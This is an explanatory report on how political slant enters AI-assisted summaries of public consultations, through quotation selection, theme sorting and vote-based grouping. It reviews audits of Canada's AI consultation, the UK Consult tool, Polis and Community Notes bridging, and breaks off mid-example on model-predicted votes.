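The simplest quote-grounded summary contains only quotations. Researchers call this extractive summarisation, because a program extracts sentences instead of writing new ones. Another kind consists of written claims, each linked to the quotations behind it. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) describes such a system for transcripts. The system picks out quotations, gives them short labels and groups the labels into themes, so a reader can trace any theme back to someone's words. *How can LLMs Support Policy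 Researchers?* (2026) takes a similar approach to Reddit posts, producing reports that contain themes, a model's description of each theme, and representative quotations.

The quotations need checking, because a model asked to copy a sentence may change it or make one up. In the workflow for policy researchers, a person compared each quotation with the original, but a program can do this faster. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, used GPT-4o-mini to pick quotations from online posts. A program then discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the post character for character. This removed quotations that were paraphrased, were missing words or had altered punctuation, and left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

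Researchers disagree about how often models invent quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) responds to a study which implied that all the quotations in an AI analysis were fabricated. Its author ran a different analysis, checked 21 of its 273 quotations, and found them all in the data. With a sample that small, the failure rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent. A council doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because a program can check every quotation in seconds.

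Exact matching removes invented quotations and any framing slant that comes from rewording people's comments, such as changing "furious" to "concerned" inside a quotation. If the program also stores the number of the letter each quotation came from, the summary can't credit one person's words to another.

But a quotation can match exactly and still mislead. Suppose a landlord in Eastmere writes, "I'd support the cap if it exempted people who let out one flat." The program would accept "I'd support the cap" as a quotation because those words appear together in the letter. Allowing only whole sentences would prevent this cut, but a summary could still quote "I like the idea of a cap" and omit the next sentence, "In practice it would ruin me." A link to the full letter at least lets readers check the context.

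### Accurate quotations in the wrong proportions

Eastmere's consultation on capping rent rises received 3,600 letters for the cap and 2,400 against, or 60 supportive letters for every 40 opposing ones. If a model is 1.5 times as likely to quote any given supportive letter as any given opposing one, it will quote, on average, 60 × 1.5 = 90 supportive letters for every 40 opposing ones. Supporters then get 90 / (90 + 40), or about 69 per cent of the quotations, even though every quotation is accurate.

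More generally, if supporters wrote a share *p* of the letters and the model is *r* times as likely to quote a given letter from a supporter as one from anyone else, supporters' share of the quotations is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to a summary with 20 quotations.

| The model's preference | Supportive quotations (%) | Supportive quotations out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
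| Supporters, 1.5 to 1 | 69 | 14 |
| Supporters, 1.5 to 1, at two stages | 77 | 15 |
| Opponents, 1.5 to 1 | 50 | 10 |

If the model makes a shortlist and then picks from it with the same preference, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). The slant in the last row is the easiest to miss, because a model that favours the opponents produces an even split, which looks like careful balance.

One summary is rarely enough to reveal the preference, because a random draw of 20 letters would include 14 or more from supporters about a quarter of the time. Staff could instead have the model pick ten quotations from each of 40 random batches of letters. A fair selector would pick about 240 supportive quotations out of 400, and this model would pick about 275, a difference too large to be chance.

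Counting quotations can also distort the totals. The chatbot study collected more than four quotations per post on average, and a long letter usually contains more quotable sentences than a short one. If Eastmere ranked its themes by the number of quotations, as the workflow for policy researchers does, one landlord quoted six times would count as much as six tenants quoted once each.

### Which sentence, in what order, after what introduction?

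Even with 12 supporters and eight opponents, the choice of sentences can make one side look more articulate. These are both accurate quotations from opponents of the cap:

> "We spent every spare pound on the roof last year, and under this cap we couldn't have."

> "its theft and you people no it"

If a summary quotes 12 supporters at their most eloquent and eight opponents in sentences like the second, it has the right proportions but makes the case against the cap look much weaker than it was. Exact matching makes this slightly worse, because a quotation with corrected spelling would fail the check. Choosing the right letters isn't enough, because both sentences might come from the same letter.

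The order of the quotations matters too, since a reader in a hurry may see only the first few. The model often writes the text between quotations, and exact matching doesn't check that text, so loaded verbs such as "claimed" can still slant how a quotation is introduced. The summary's claims can also go further than the quotations attached to them. If the summary states that landlords would leave the market and links to one letter that reads "I'd have to sell," the link works and the quotation is real, but it is evidence about only one landlord.

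Some of this is easy to fix by introducing every quotation in the same way ("A supporter wrote" or "An opponent wrote") and alternating which side comes first. Someone still has to check whether each quotation supports the claim next to it.

### Extractive programs had this problem before language models

A selector can produce selection slant without having political opinions. Older extractive programs mostly scored sentences by simple features, such as how many common words they contained. Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh (2018), in *Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization*, showed that many of these programs represented social groups unfairly, but didn't propose a remedy. A longer follow-up, *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018), tested eight programs on three collections of tweets and proposed quotas.

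One collection had 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. Earlier researchers had labelled each tweet by the candidate it supported or attacked. Each program picked 50 tweets. The table shows how many tweets four of the programs picked from each group, and how many they would have picked if they had matched the collection's proportions exactly.

| Selector | Pro-Republican | Pro-Democratic | Neutral |
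|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proportions | 30.9 | 15.5 | 3.6 |
| LSA | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| SumBasic | 27 | 23 | 0 |
| Luhn | 34 | 13 | 3 |
| SummaRuNNer (neural network) | 34 | 15 | 1 |

SumBasic and Luhn both look for frequent words, but SumBasic picked too many pro-Democratic tweets and Luhn too few. Tweet quality doesn't explain this, because Dash and colleagues found that the groups' tweets contained similar numbers of informative words and overlapped about equally with summaries people had made.

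They also borrowed a test from US employment law. A group suffers "adverse impact" if its members' chance of selection is less than 80 per cent of the chance for the group most likely to be selected. In Eastmere, a summary with 14 quotations from the 3,600 supporters and six from the 2,400 opponents would fail, since an opponent's chance of being quoted would be only 64 per cent of a supporter's. A summary with 20 quotations would pass if 11 to 13 of them came from supporters.

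### What quotas cost

Dash and colleagues proposed three ways to enforce quotas. The simplest summarises each group separately and joins the results. Another takes the ranking from an existing program and moves members of the smaller group up where necessary, though it works only with two groups. The third, FairSumm, chooses all the tweets together by maximising a score:

*F*(*S*) = λ₁*L*(*S*) + λ₂*R*(*S*)

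Here *S* is the set of chosen tweets, and the two λs are weights. *L* adds up how similar the chosen tweets are to all the tweets in the collection, so it rewards coverage. *R* rewards variety. The program sorts similar tweets into clusters, then adds up the value of the chosen tweets in each cluster and takes the square root of each total. If each tweet is worth 1, the first from a cluster adds 1 to the score, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so choosing from a different cluster soon raises the score more. The quota caps the number of tweets the program may take from each political group.

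Quotas didn't reduce the quality of the election-tweet summaries, measured by word overlap with summaries made by three people. FairSumm scored 0.460 without quotas, 0.467 with equal quotas and 0.490 with proportional ones. Proportional quotas may have done best because the three people had chosen tweets in roughly those proportions. Summarising each group separately with proportional quotas scored lower, at 0.454, probably because it repeats points that both groups make. *Fair Summarization* (2024) notes that fairness has lowered quality in some other research.

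But equal quotas can create false balance. Neutral tweets got 16 of the 50 places, although only 7 per cent of all the tweets were neutral.

Quotas also depend on correct labels. Dash and colleagues tested this on 488 tweets about the #MeToo movement by randomly switching the recorded gender of some authors. With correct labels, equal quotas gave 25 tweets by women and 25 by men. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, the true split was 29 to 21, close to the 30 to 20 split that the program produced without quotas.

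A correct quota can still waste space when one side repeats itself. In Eastmere, 2,400 of the 3,600 supporters sent the same tenants' union letter, so on average eight of 12 randomly chosen supportive quotations would come from identical letters. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) measures how well a summary covers each group's texts, taking repetition into account. In its human evaluation, this measure fitted the researchers' definition of fairness better than proportional counts did. The paper also tested 13 language models on news, tweets and reviews, and found that most of the models over-represented particular groups.

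### Language models as selectors

*Polarization by Default* (2026) is the closest test of how current models select content. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose the top ten posts from pools of 100 real posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. They ran 540,000 simulated selections with six prompts that asked for different kinds of posts, such as popular, informative or neutral ones.

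On Twitter/X, the models picked too many posts by left-leaning authors, even though right-leaning authors were the largest group in the data. This mostly persisted whichever prompt the models received, which suggests that a neutrality prompt won't reliably remove slant from the choice of quotations. The researchers inferred each author's politics from their profile, which introduces some error. Recommending posts also differs from choosing quotations to represent a group, though a council that asks for "the 20 most useful comments" is setting a very similar task.

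Models have also favoured some news sources over others. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News or the *New York Post*. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, which almost always went outside the list of ten outlets it had been given. This is weaker evidence about how models treat public comments, because a model may prefer an outlet for its reputation, and most people who write to a council have no public reputation.

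### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

The most detailed audit of a real consultation summary concerns Canada's AI strategy. In October 2025, the Canadian government collected about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. It used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find common themes, and people reviewed the work at several stages. The official report was written in ordinary prose. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026), Sachit Mahajan of ETH Zurich measured how well the report reflected the answers on two topics: education and skills, and safety and public trust. The audit covers 5,253 records from 2,861 participants, where a record is everything one person wrote on one topic.

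The official summary of each topic had six sentences. An embedding model turned every record and every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A record's coverage is its similarity to whichever of the six sentences it most resembles:

*c*(*i*) = max cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the list for record *i*, *s*ⱼ is the list for sentence *j*, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If a teacher's answer scores 0.6 against one sentence and lower against the other five, its coverage is 0.6.

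Mahajan's audit no longer supports the claim that the official summaries covered the records worse than random text, but it doesn't firmly establish that they covered them better. In the first version, from April 2026, Mahajan reported that the summaries covered the records 9.1 and 8.0 per cent worse than six randomly chosen responses did. But each response could combine answers to three questions, so six responses might contain much more text than six sentences. In the revised version, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The summaries had higher average coverage, but whether that advantage was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

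The revised version still finds uneven coverage. It was lowest for people who criticised educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight. In several of the better-covered groups, few or no records fell below the low-coverage threshold.

The April version gives figures for each group, which the revision may have changed. It set the threshold at one standard deviation below average coverage. On education, 78.6 per cent of the 173 records criticising educational technology fell below it, compared with none of the 335 about workforce skills. On trust, 88.1 per cent of the 193 records expressing distrust in technology and oversight fell below it. Overall, 16.9 per cent of records on education and 15.3 per cent on trust fell below the threshold. These totals are less important than the concentration among critics, because about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped set of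 scores falls that far below the average, however good the summary is.

That concentration also seems to depend less on the embedding model. In April, Mahajan compared three models, and the same groups were at a disadvantage under all of them. The rankings of individuals were less consistent, with correlations between models of 0.67 to 0.86. The audit is therefore better for finding neglected groups than for checking whether the summary reflected one person's answer.

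Coverage also depended on how people wrote. In the April analysis, the shortest fifth of responses had coverage about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar ones (the average was just over 0.5). Assertive language raised coverage by about 0.02. Of the 2,392 people who wrote on both topics, 154 fell below the threshold both times, while chance alone would produce about 54. Some people may write in a way that summaries tend to miss, whatever the subject.

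However, similarity is an imperfect measure of fair treatment. The official summary on trust mentioned strong scepticism, yet the most distrustful group still had very low coverage. One general sentence may have represented that group inadequately, or the measure may score general wording too low. Mahajan acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish a view the summary left out from one it faithfully condensed. It also can't show whether the models or the staff who drafted the report caused the gaps. Critics of AI come from both left and right, so this is selection slant against dissent rather than against a party.

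### Would quotations have done better?

The revised audit suggests that the prose summaries could have covered more of the submissions. Mahajan also built summaries from extracts, within the same length limit, and tested them on submissions not used to choose the extracts. Coverage improved on average and among the worst-covered submissions. The measure may favour extracts, though, because they share the style of the other submissions. A set of extracts could also be harder to follow than six sentences of prose.

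Checking quotations is not enough, because exact matching, like any check that starts from the summary, can't find what the summary left out. In the April version, about 77 per cent of the key phrases in the education summary came from the submissions, but only 13 per cent of the key phrases in the submissions appeared in the summary. Six sentences with 30 key phrases could never include most of the more than 2,200 in the submissions, so Mahajan goes too far in interpreting this gap as selective extraction.

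Quotations would also have made disagreements easier to check. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), the law professor Michael Geist compared the government's account of 32 expert papers with his own AI summaries of them. He found that the government presented the experts as agreeing on trust and safety, although they disagreed about how far and how fast to regulate. He could make the comparison only because the government had published the papers.

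### Choosing a selection rule

The rules for choosing quotations control different things, so a council may want to combine them.

| Rule | What it controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw within each side | Preference for particular letters | Misses rare arguments and repeats form letters |
| Quota for each side | Share of quotations | Needs accurate labels and leaves the choice within each side open |
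| Quota for each argument | Coverage of arguments | Needs a reliable list of arguments |
| Published criteria | Hidden or changing standards | The criteria may favour one side |

Of these rules, only a random draw entirely removes the selector's taste, but it often misses uncommon arguments. If 5 per cent of Eastmere's opponents mention retired people who let out one flat, eight random letters from opponents will miss that argument about two thirds of the time. Quotas for each argument would include it, but they depend on how somebody has sorted the letters. Some voting rules can guarantee places to any group above a certain size.

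Publishing the selection criteria lets readers see the slant, though it doesn't remove it. The chatbot study printed its full prompt, which told the model to prioritise distress, loneliness and difficulty stopping. Those priorities were sensible for research on overreliance, and a reader who wanted to know whether teenagers enjoy chatbots could tell from the prompt not to rely on those quotations. Canada's report gave readers much less information. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that it described respondents as strongly emphasising the need for AI talent without making clear who or how many did.

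Criteria that sound neutral can still favour one side. Asking for the clearest comments would favour whichever side has more practised writers, and asking for personal stories would probably help tenants facing eviction more than economists worried about housing supply.

Exact quotations can also reveal who wrote them. The Canadian government removed names from the responses it published, but BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* warns that anecdotes and descriptions of people's jobs could still identify them. In Eastmere, neighbours might easily recognise the only landlord who replaced a roof last year. The council could ask permission to quote or choose a less revealing sentence, but asking permission would slant the selection if the people who refuse are mostly on one side.

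To choose its 20 quotations, Eastmere could first merge identical letters, recording how many people signed them. It could then reserve 12 places for supporters and eight for opponents, and divide each side's places among its main arguments. For each place, a program would draw three letters at random, and staff would choose the clearest quotation from them. Staff could still favour one side a little, but much less than if they or a model chose from all 6,000 letters.

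## How does slant enter when comments are sorted into groups, and what limits it?

A council has to sort comments by argument before it can give each argument its share of the quotations. Sorting comments by meaning produces themes, such as parking or clean air. Language models now do much of this sorting, so their politics can affect the themes. A council can also have residents vote on each other's statements and group the people who vote alike. These groups are calculated from the votes, so a model's politics can affect them much less, but someone still has to choose the statements.

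### From comments to themes

The traditional way to find themes by computer has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each comment into a list of numbers, or vector.
2. A clustering program puts comments with similar vectors together.
3. A person or a language model names each cluster, which becomes a theme.
4. The program assigns the comments to themes and counts them.

Vectors capture a comment's topic better than its position. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) found in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that a statement and its opposite had almost identical vectors. In Eastmere, "closing the street will save the shops" and "closing the street will kill the shops" would probably fall into the same cluster.

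Clustering can also leave comments out. *In your own words* (2026) tested BERTopic, a widely used program that gives each text one theme at most, on survey answers about race, gender and sexual orientation. BERTopic classified 17 to 30 per cent of the answers as "noise" and gave them no theme. In a consultation, unusual views are the most likely to be left out this way.

The list of themes can be slanted even if every comment is assigned to the right theme. Both lists below describe the same 1,000 Eastmere comments, 700 of which oppose the closure.

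| Fairer list | People | Slanted list | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trade | 310 | A healthier, safer street | 260 |
| Traffic in the side streets | 240 | Side-street congestion | 130 |
| A safer walk to school | 140 | Customer parking | 120 |
| Cleaner air | 95 | Side-street noise | 110 |
| Access to the pharmacy | 90 | Deliveries | 100 |
| Less noise | 70 | Shop rents | 90 |
| | | Other | 90 |

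The slanted list merges the supporters' three arguments into one theme of 260 people, some of whom made more than one argument. It splits the opponents' two biggest arguments into five themes and puts the pharmacy under "Other". The top theme now supports the closure, and its name is worded in the supporters' favour. Someone who checked whether each comment matched its theme would find no mistakes. *When Models Disagree* cites research that makes a similar point about public services, where categories reflect contested value choices that accuracy scores don't reveal.

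### How Consult finds themes

The developers of Consult, the British government's tool, tried BERTopic but found that users struggled to understand its themes and couldn't easily change them. They built a component called ThemeFinder instead, which gives the whole job to a language model. The UK government's technical record from 2025, when the model was GPT-4o, describes these steps:

1. Add background information to the consultation question.
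2. Label each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. Find themes in batches of responses, using those labels to form the batches.
4. Merge similar themes from different batches.
5. Reword any theme that implies agreement or disagreement.
6. Match each response to the themes and give a reason.

Labelling positions first helps keep opposite views apart while the model looks for themes. But the merging step can bring them back together, and the rewording step then hides the difference. Eastmere's 240 opponents of the closure who fear traffic in the side streets and 140 supporters who want a safer walk to school could all end up under "road safety". An official who reads "Road safety: 380 people" may well assume that most of them want the closure. Printing the numbers for and against next to each theme would fix this, as long as the labels are right. In an early test, the labels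 matched a senior adviser's judgement about 85 per cent of the time.

### How well does it agree with people?

The evaluations of Consult mostly test the matching step. They use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one.

| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | Not measured |
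| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish figure comes from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The water figures come from the UK government. The benefits figures come from *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. For that report, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses.

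The design of the benefits evaluation made it likely that Consult would appear to agree with reviewers more than they agreed with each other, as it did. The reviewers saw Consult's themes and corrected them, and two people who edit the same draft usually differ more from each other than from the draft. If two reviewers each change a random quarter of the responses, each agrees with Consult on 75 per cent, but both leave only 56 per cent unchanged.

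People may also accept labels that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), a similar tool scored 0.75 against people who had labelled the responses without seeing its labels, and 0.93 against people who had edited its labels. The questions differed between the tests, so seeing the tool's labels may not explain the whole gap.

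None of these evaluations measured political slant. The Incubator for AI reports "no evidence of bias", but it compared only the F1 scores for people with and without a disability or health condition (0.819 and 0.815). That was a sensible check for a consultation on disability benefits. The Department for Transport checked age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent pattern. It tested only the matching step, on three questions, with people from an online research panel. Reviewers in Scotland believed that Consult reduced bias because its themes came from the responses instead of officials' expectations, but nobody measured this.

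A few of the results suggest where political slant could go unnoticed. On one Scottish question, Consult matched 318 responses to theme A and 277 to theme B. After the reviewers' corrections, A had 250 and B had 329. Makinson and colleagues treat this as a small change because no theme moved more than one place in the ranking. But if A was a supporters' argument and B an opponents', the correction changed which side had the most common argument. Readers can't tell whether this happened, because the evaluation replaces the themes' names with letters.

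Consult also rarely flagged that a theme was missing. It used the label "Other" 47 times in the Scottish consultation, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers sometimes used it for a new argument, sometimes by mistake, and sometimes to record negative sentiment. This last use suggests that the neutral theme names left no room for plain opposition.

In the benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of responses, which the evaluation describes as reassuring. That is still about 3,200 responses, and the evaluation doesn't report which side they came from.

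Campaign responses were harder to sort. When two people reviewed responses from a campaign website on the benefits changes, Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was only 0.48. In a follow-up with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. Campaigns usually support one side, so a tool that sorts campaign responses badly could distort that side's case more than the other's.

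### Grouping people by their votes

Polis is an open-source platform that public bodies in Taiwan, Finland and other countries have used. It shows participants one short statement at a time, and they choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of up to 140 characters. The software then forms opinion groups from a table of votes like this one, where 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass.

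| Resident | Close the street | Put disabled parking by the pharmacy | Run more buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes vary most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. Here the main direction reflects votes on the closure. Disabled parking has no effect because everyone agrees on it. K-means then places a few centre points on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. A and B form one group, and C and D form the other.

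The grouping uses only the votes, so a language model can't slant it by misreading a sarcastic comment or choosing a loaded name. But votes don't show people's reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that tools built on short statements and votes may miss the reasoning that people need to find agreement.

### Who chooses the statements?

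The groups depend heavily on which statements people get to vote on. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers typically wrote 23 statements before a conversation opened. These statements matter because, according to Small and colleagues, about 90 per cent of participants vote without writing any of their own. Repeating a topic also gives it more weight. If eight of Eastmere's statements are about parking and one is about buses, a disagreement over parking counts about eight times as much when the software compares two residents' votes. Small and colleagues warn that people could exploit this to keep a divisive issue at the centre of the conversation.

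Organisers can also reject statements, and they rejected about 45 per cent of all those participants submitted, though the share was far lower in a typical conversation. Gelauff found that rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes drew more passes than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that organisers were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant statements, not controversial ones. But in about half of the conversations, participants could see a statement only after an organiser approved it, so many rejected statements received no votes and can't be checked this way.

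The software then uses a formula to show statements more often if people agree with them. The formula was in use from 2018, except for about 16 months when a bug disabled it. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, if both separate the groups equally well. If the closure's supporters arrive first, their votes could push opposing statements out of sight before their opponents log in.

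Even the number of groups is partly a software setting. Polis forms two to five groups, so it can't find that the public forms a single group. It also starts each calculation from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine. Neither number is necessarily right, but an official who reads that residents "fall into two camps" should know that another calculation might have found four. Polis also looks for statements with support across its groups, so a change in the groups can change which statements it identifies.

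### Adding a language model to Polis

In 2023 the organisation that maintains Polis worked with Anthropic to test an early version of Claude on a conversation among 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude sorted the comments into topics that matched what Small and colleagues expected from their own analysis, but they didn't test the topics for slant.

When Claude was asked to vote on the residents' comments, as a measure of its politics, its votes were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive of the two groups. This leaning didn't affect how the groups were formed, because they were based on residents' votes, but Claude also described the groups. One summary credited the progressive group with "protecting marginalized groups", a phrase that its members might choose but their opponents might dispute. A model's politics can therefore slant the names or descriptions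 it gives to groups, even when it had no part in forming them.

Small and colleagues recommended showing participants the summaries so they could correct them, and warned against replacing people's votes with a model's predictions. They had also seen moderators remove reasonable statements that challenged the framing of a conversation, so they changed their advice and now recommended removing only abusive statements.

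Some of this is out of date. Early versions of Claude could read only a small batch of comments at a time, and the summaries improved markedly when a newer version could read the whole conversation. Two related platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit, no longer use the Polis grouping software, so the quirks Gelauff found may not apply to them.

Newer research also casts doubt on using models to write statements that everyone might support, which the 2023 paper explored. Claude's attempts included "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, used simulated readers to score the vagueness of statements in two large public discussions. Vaguer statements didn't attract broader support, and they seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

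### Which safeguards have been tested?

There are several ways to check how comments have been sorted, but these evaluations tested them only for accuracy, if at all.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | Tested for accuracy? | Tested for political slant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve the themes | Missing or merged arguments | Yes | No |
| Both sides approve the names | Loaded names | No | No |
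| Repeated runs | Themes that depend on chance or order | Yes | No |
| Published assignments | Errors that staff missed | No | No |

People probably need to approve the themes. When the Department for Transport tested its tool without human help, the tool found only about 75 per cent of the themes that people had found. The department therefore has staff read a random sample of responses as well as the proposed themes, so they have a chance to notice what is missing. The tool also keeps a separate list of rare but important points, which could keep the pharmacy argument from being grouped under "Other".

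But the people who approve the themes can also add slant. Scottish officials found the work exhausting and later thought they had changed too much, because many responses they had marked "Other" fitted themes they had left off the final list. They also split a theme about all the characteristics that equality law protects into one theme for each. This may have helped them make decisions, but each part of a split theme ranks lower than the whole theme would have.

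Having a supporter and an opponent approve each group's name would add little work. Both might accept "getting to the shops by car", but an opponent of the closure would probably reject "car dependence".

The transport department's tool also runs the analysis several times with the responses in different orders, and assigns a theme only if most runs agree. This improved accuracy, but it can't remove a lean that appears in every run. Changing the settings may reveal more. Eastmere could ask for eight themes, then 15, then 30. If the top theme changes from one side of the debate to the other, Eastmere shouldn't put the ranking in the headline.

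Publishing each comment's theme and position lets outsiders repeat the count, provided the comments don't identify their authors. Gelauff used Polis's public data to find the problems above, although the files lack the history needed to reproduce the original groups. For Eastmere, the most useful check would be to compare the share of each side placed under "Other". If 84 of the 700 opponents are there but only nine of the 300 supporters, the themes don't fit 12 per cent of one side and 3 per cent of the other. Consult already labels responses as for or against, so its evaluators could run the same comparison with very little extra work.

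## Does ranking statements by support across opposing groups control slant?

If a council ranks residents' statements by how many people agree with them, the ranking will tend to favour the larger side. Bridging-based ranking favours statements that do well in groups that usually disagree, so a big group can't win on numbers alone. A model's political slant can't affect the scores if residents supply the votes, but slant can return if a model predicts them. The ranking also measures common ground rather than overall public support.

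In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe the aim of bridging as building understanding and trust across divides without making everyone believe the same things. They were particularly concerned with social media, because feeds that reward clicks and reactions can reward divisive posts.

### Scoring by the least convinced group

The simplest method, max-min agreement, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group:

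score(*s*) = min *a*(*s*, *G*)

Here *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, and the minimum is over all the groups.

Suppose 1,000 Eastmere residents vote on statements about the shopping street. Of these, 800 usually drive to the shops and 200 usually walk.

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Walkers who agree | All who agree | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
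| More parking near the shops | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| More buses into the centre | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Close the street for good | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.1 |

By overall support, the order is parking, buses, closure. By bridging score, it is buses, parking, closure.

If twice as many drivers voted, in the same proportions, overall support for parking would rise from 76 to 82 per cent, but the bridging scores wouldn't change. This makes it harder for a campaign to win by recruiting more people like its existing supporters. It also lets 200 walkers hold a statement back as effectively as 800 drivers can. Max-min agreement is therefore closer to equal than to proportional representation. An official who read the list as a popularity ranking would wrongly conclude that residents prefer buses to parking.

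### The Community Notes formula

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses another formula for Community Notes, which are short notes that users write to correct posts or add context. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings rather than asking about their politics.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original model, which predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

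predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

- ***μ*** is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- ***i*ᵤ** is how lenient this rater is.
- ***i*ₙ** is how helpful the note is, apart from the other terms.
- ***f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ** are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

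The program ranks notes by *i*ₙ. It fits its values to the ratings with a penalty on large values, and the penalty on *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The program therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and a note gets a high *i*ₙ only if people with varied viewpoints like it. In 2022, a note needed an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to be displayed.

The formula can give quite different scores from max-min agreement. If it places Eastmere's drivers at −1 and its walkers at +1, and we ignore the penalties and differences in leniency, *μ* + *i*ₙ is the average of the two groups' approval rates, which is 0.55 for parking, 0.60 for buses and 0.525 for closure. The order is the same as with max-min agreement, but parking is only 0.05 behind buses instead of 0.4, because strong support from drivers partly makes up for weak support from walkers. In practice,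 the penalties, missing ratings and uneven group sizes would change these numbers.

### Did it work on Community Notes?

X originally displayed a note if 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the bridging method that replaced this rule in a December 2021 survey of 7,387 users. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, while those who saw notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule were 22 per cent less likely. Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the other notes, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

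However, the method didn't make the notes equally acceptable to both parties. In a larger April 2022 survey, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after X changed how it assessed notes in February 2022. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 0.32 to 0.39. The new method also reached a verdict on fewer notes. Independent evaluators scored the later notes higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Other things changed on the platform at the same time, so the study can't prove that the new method caused any of these differences.

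All these people were judging whether a correction was helpful, which is different from agreeing with a political demand. Eastmere could make a similar distinction by asking residents both whether they agree with a statement and whether the council should consider it. A driver might oppose closing the street but still think the council should hear the case for it.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

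*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a case much closer to public input, which used both formulas. In 2024 about 120 peacebuilders took part in a joint dialogue, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. It had four steps:

1. Participants answered questions in their own words and voted on some of each other's statements. Software inferred the votes they hadn't cast.
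2. The organisers kept statements that scored well on either formula. For the Community Notes formula, they preferred statements with a high item term and a viewpoint close to zero.
3. A GPT-4 model picked out the distinct ideas and rewrote them, keeping the participants' words and phrases. Representatives of every side reviewed the results.
4. Everyone voted on all the final statements, with no inferred votes.

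At least 84 per cent of every group supported each of the ten published statements. The five demands to world leaders all had at least 90 per cent support, and participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. The statement with 84 per cent support called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion, so the method didn't produce only bland statements.

The final vote was an important safeguard against slant because it would have exposed anything the software or the language model had wrongly presented as common ground. But it couldn't bring back a good statement that an earlier step had dropped.

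The participants had also chosen to work for peace, so they were probably more willing to agree than most Israelis and Palestinians. The organisers had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how much the bridging formulas contributed.

### What happens when a model guesses the votes?

Few residents will vote on hundreds of statements, so a council may want a model to predict how each group would vote. Suppose the model overestimates walkers' support for parking by 0.3 and underestimates their support for buses by 0.2, but predicts drivers' support accurately.

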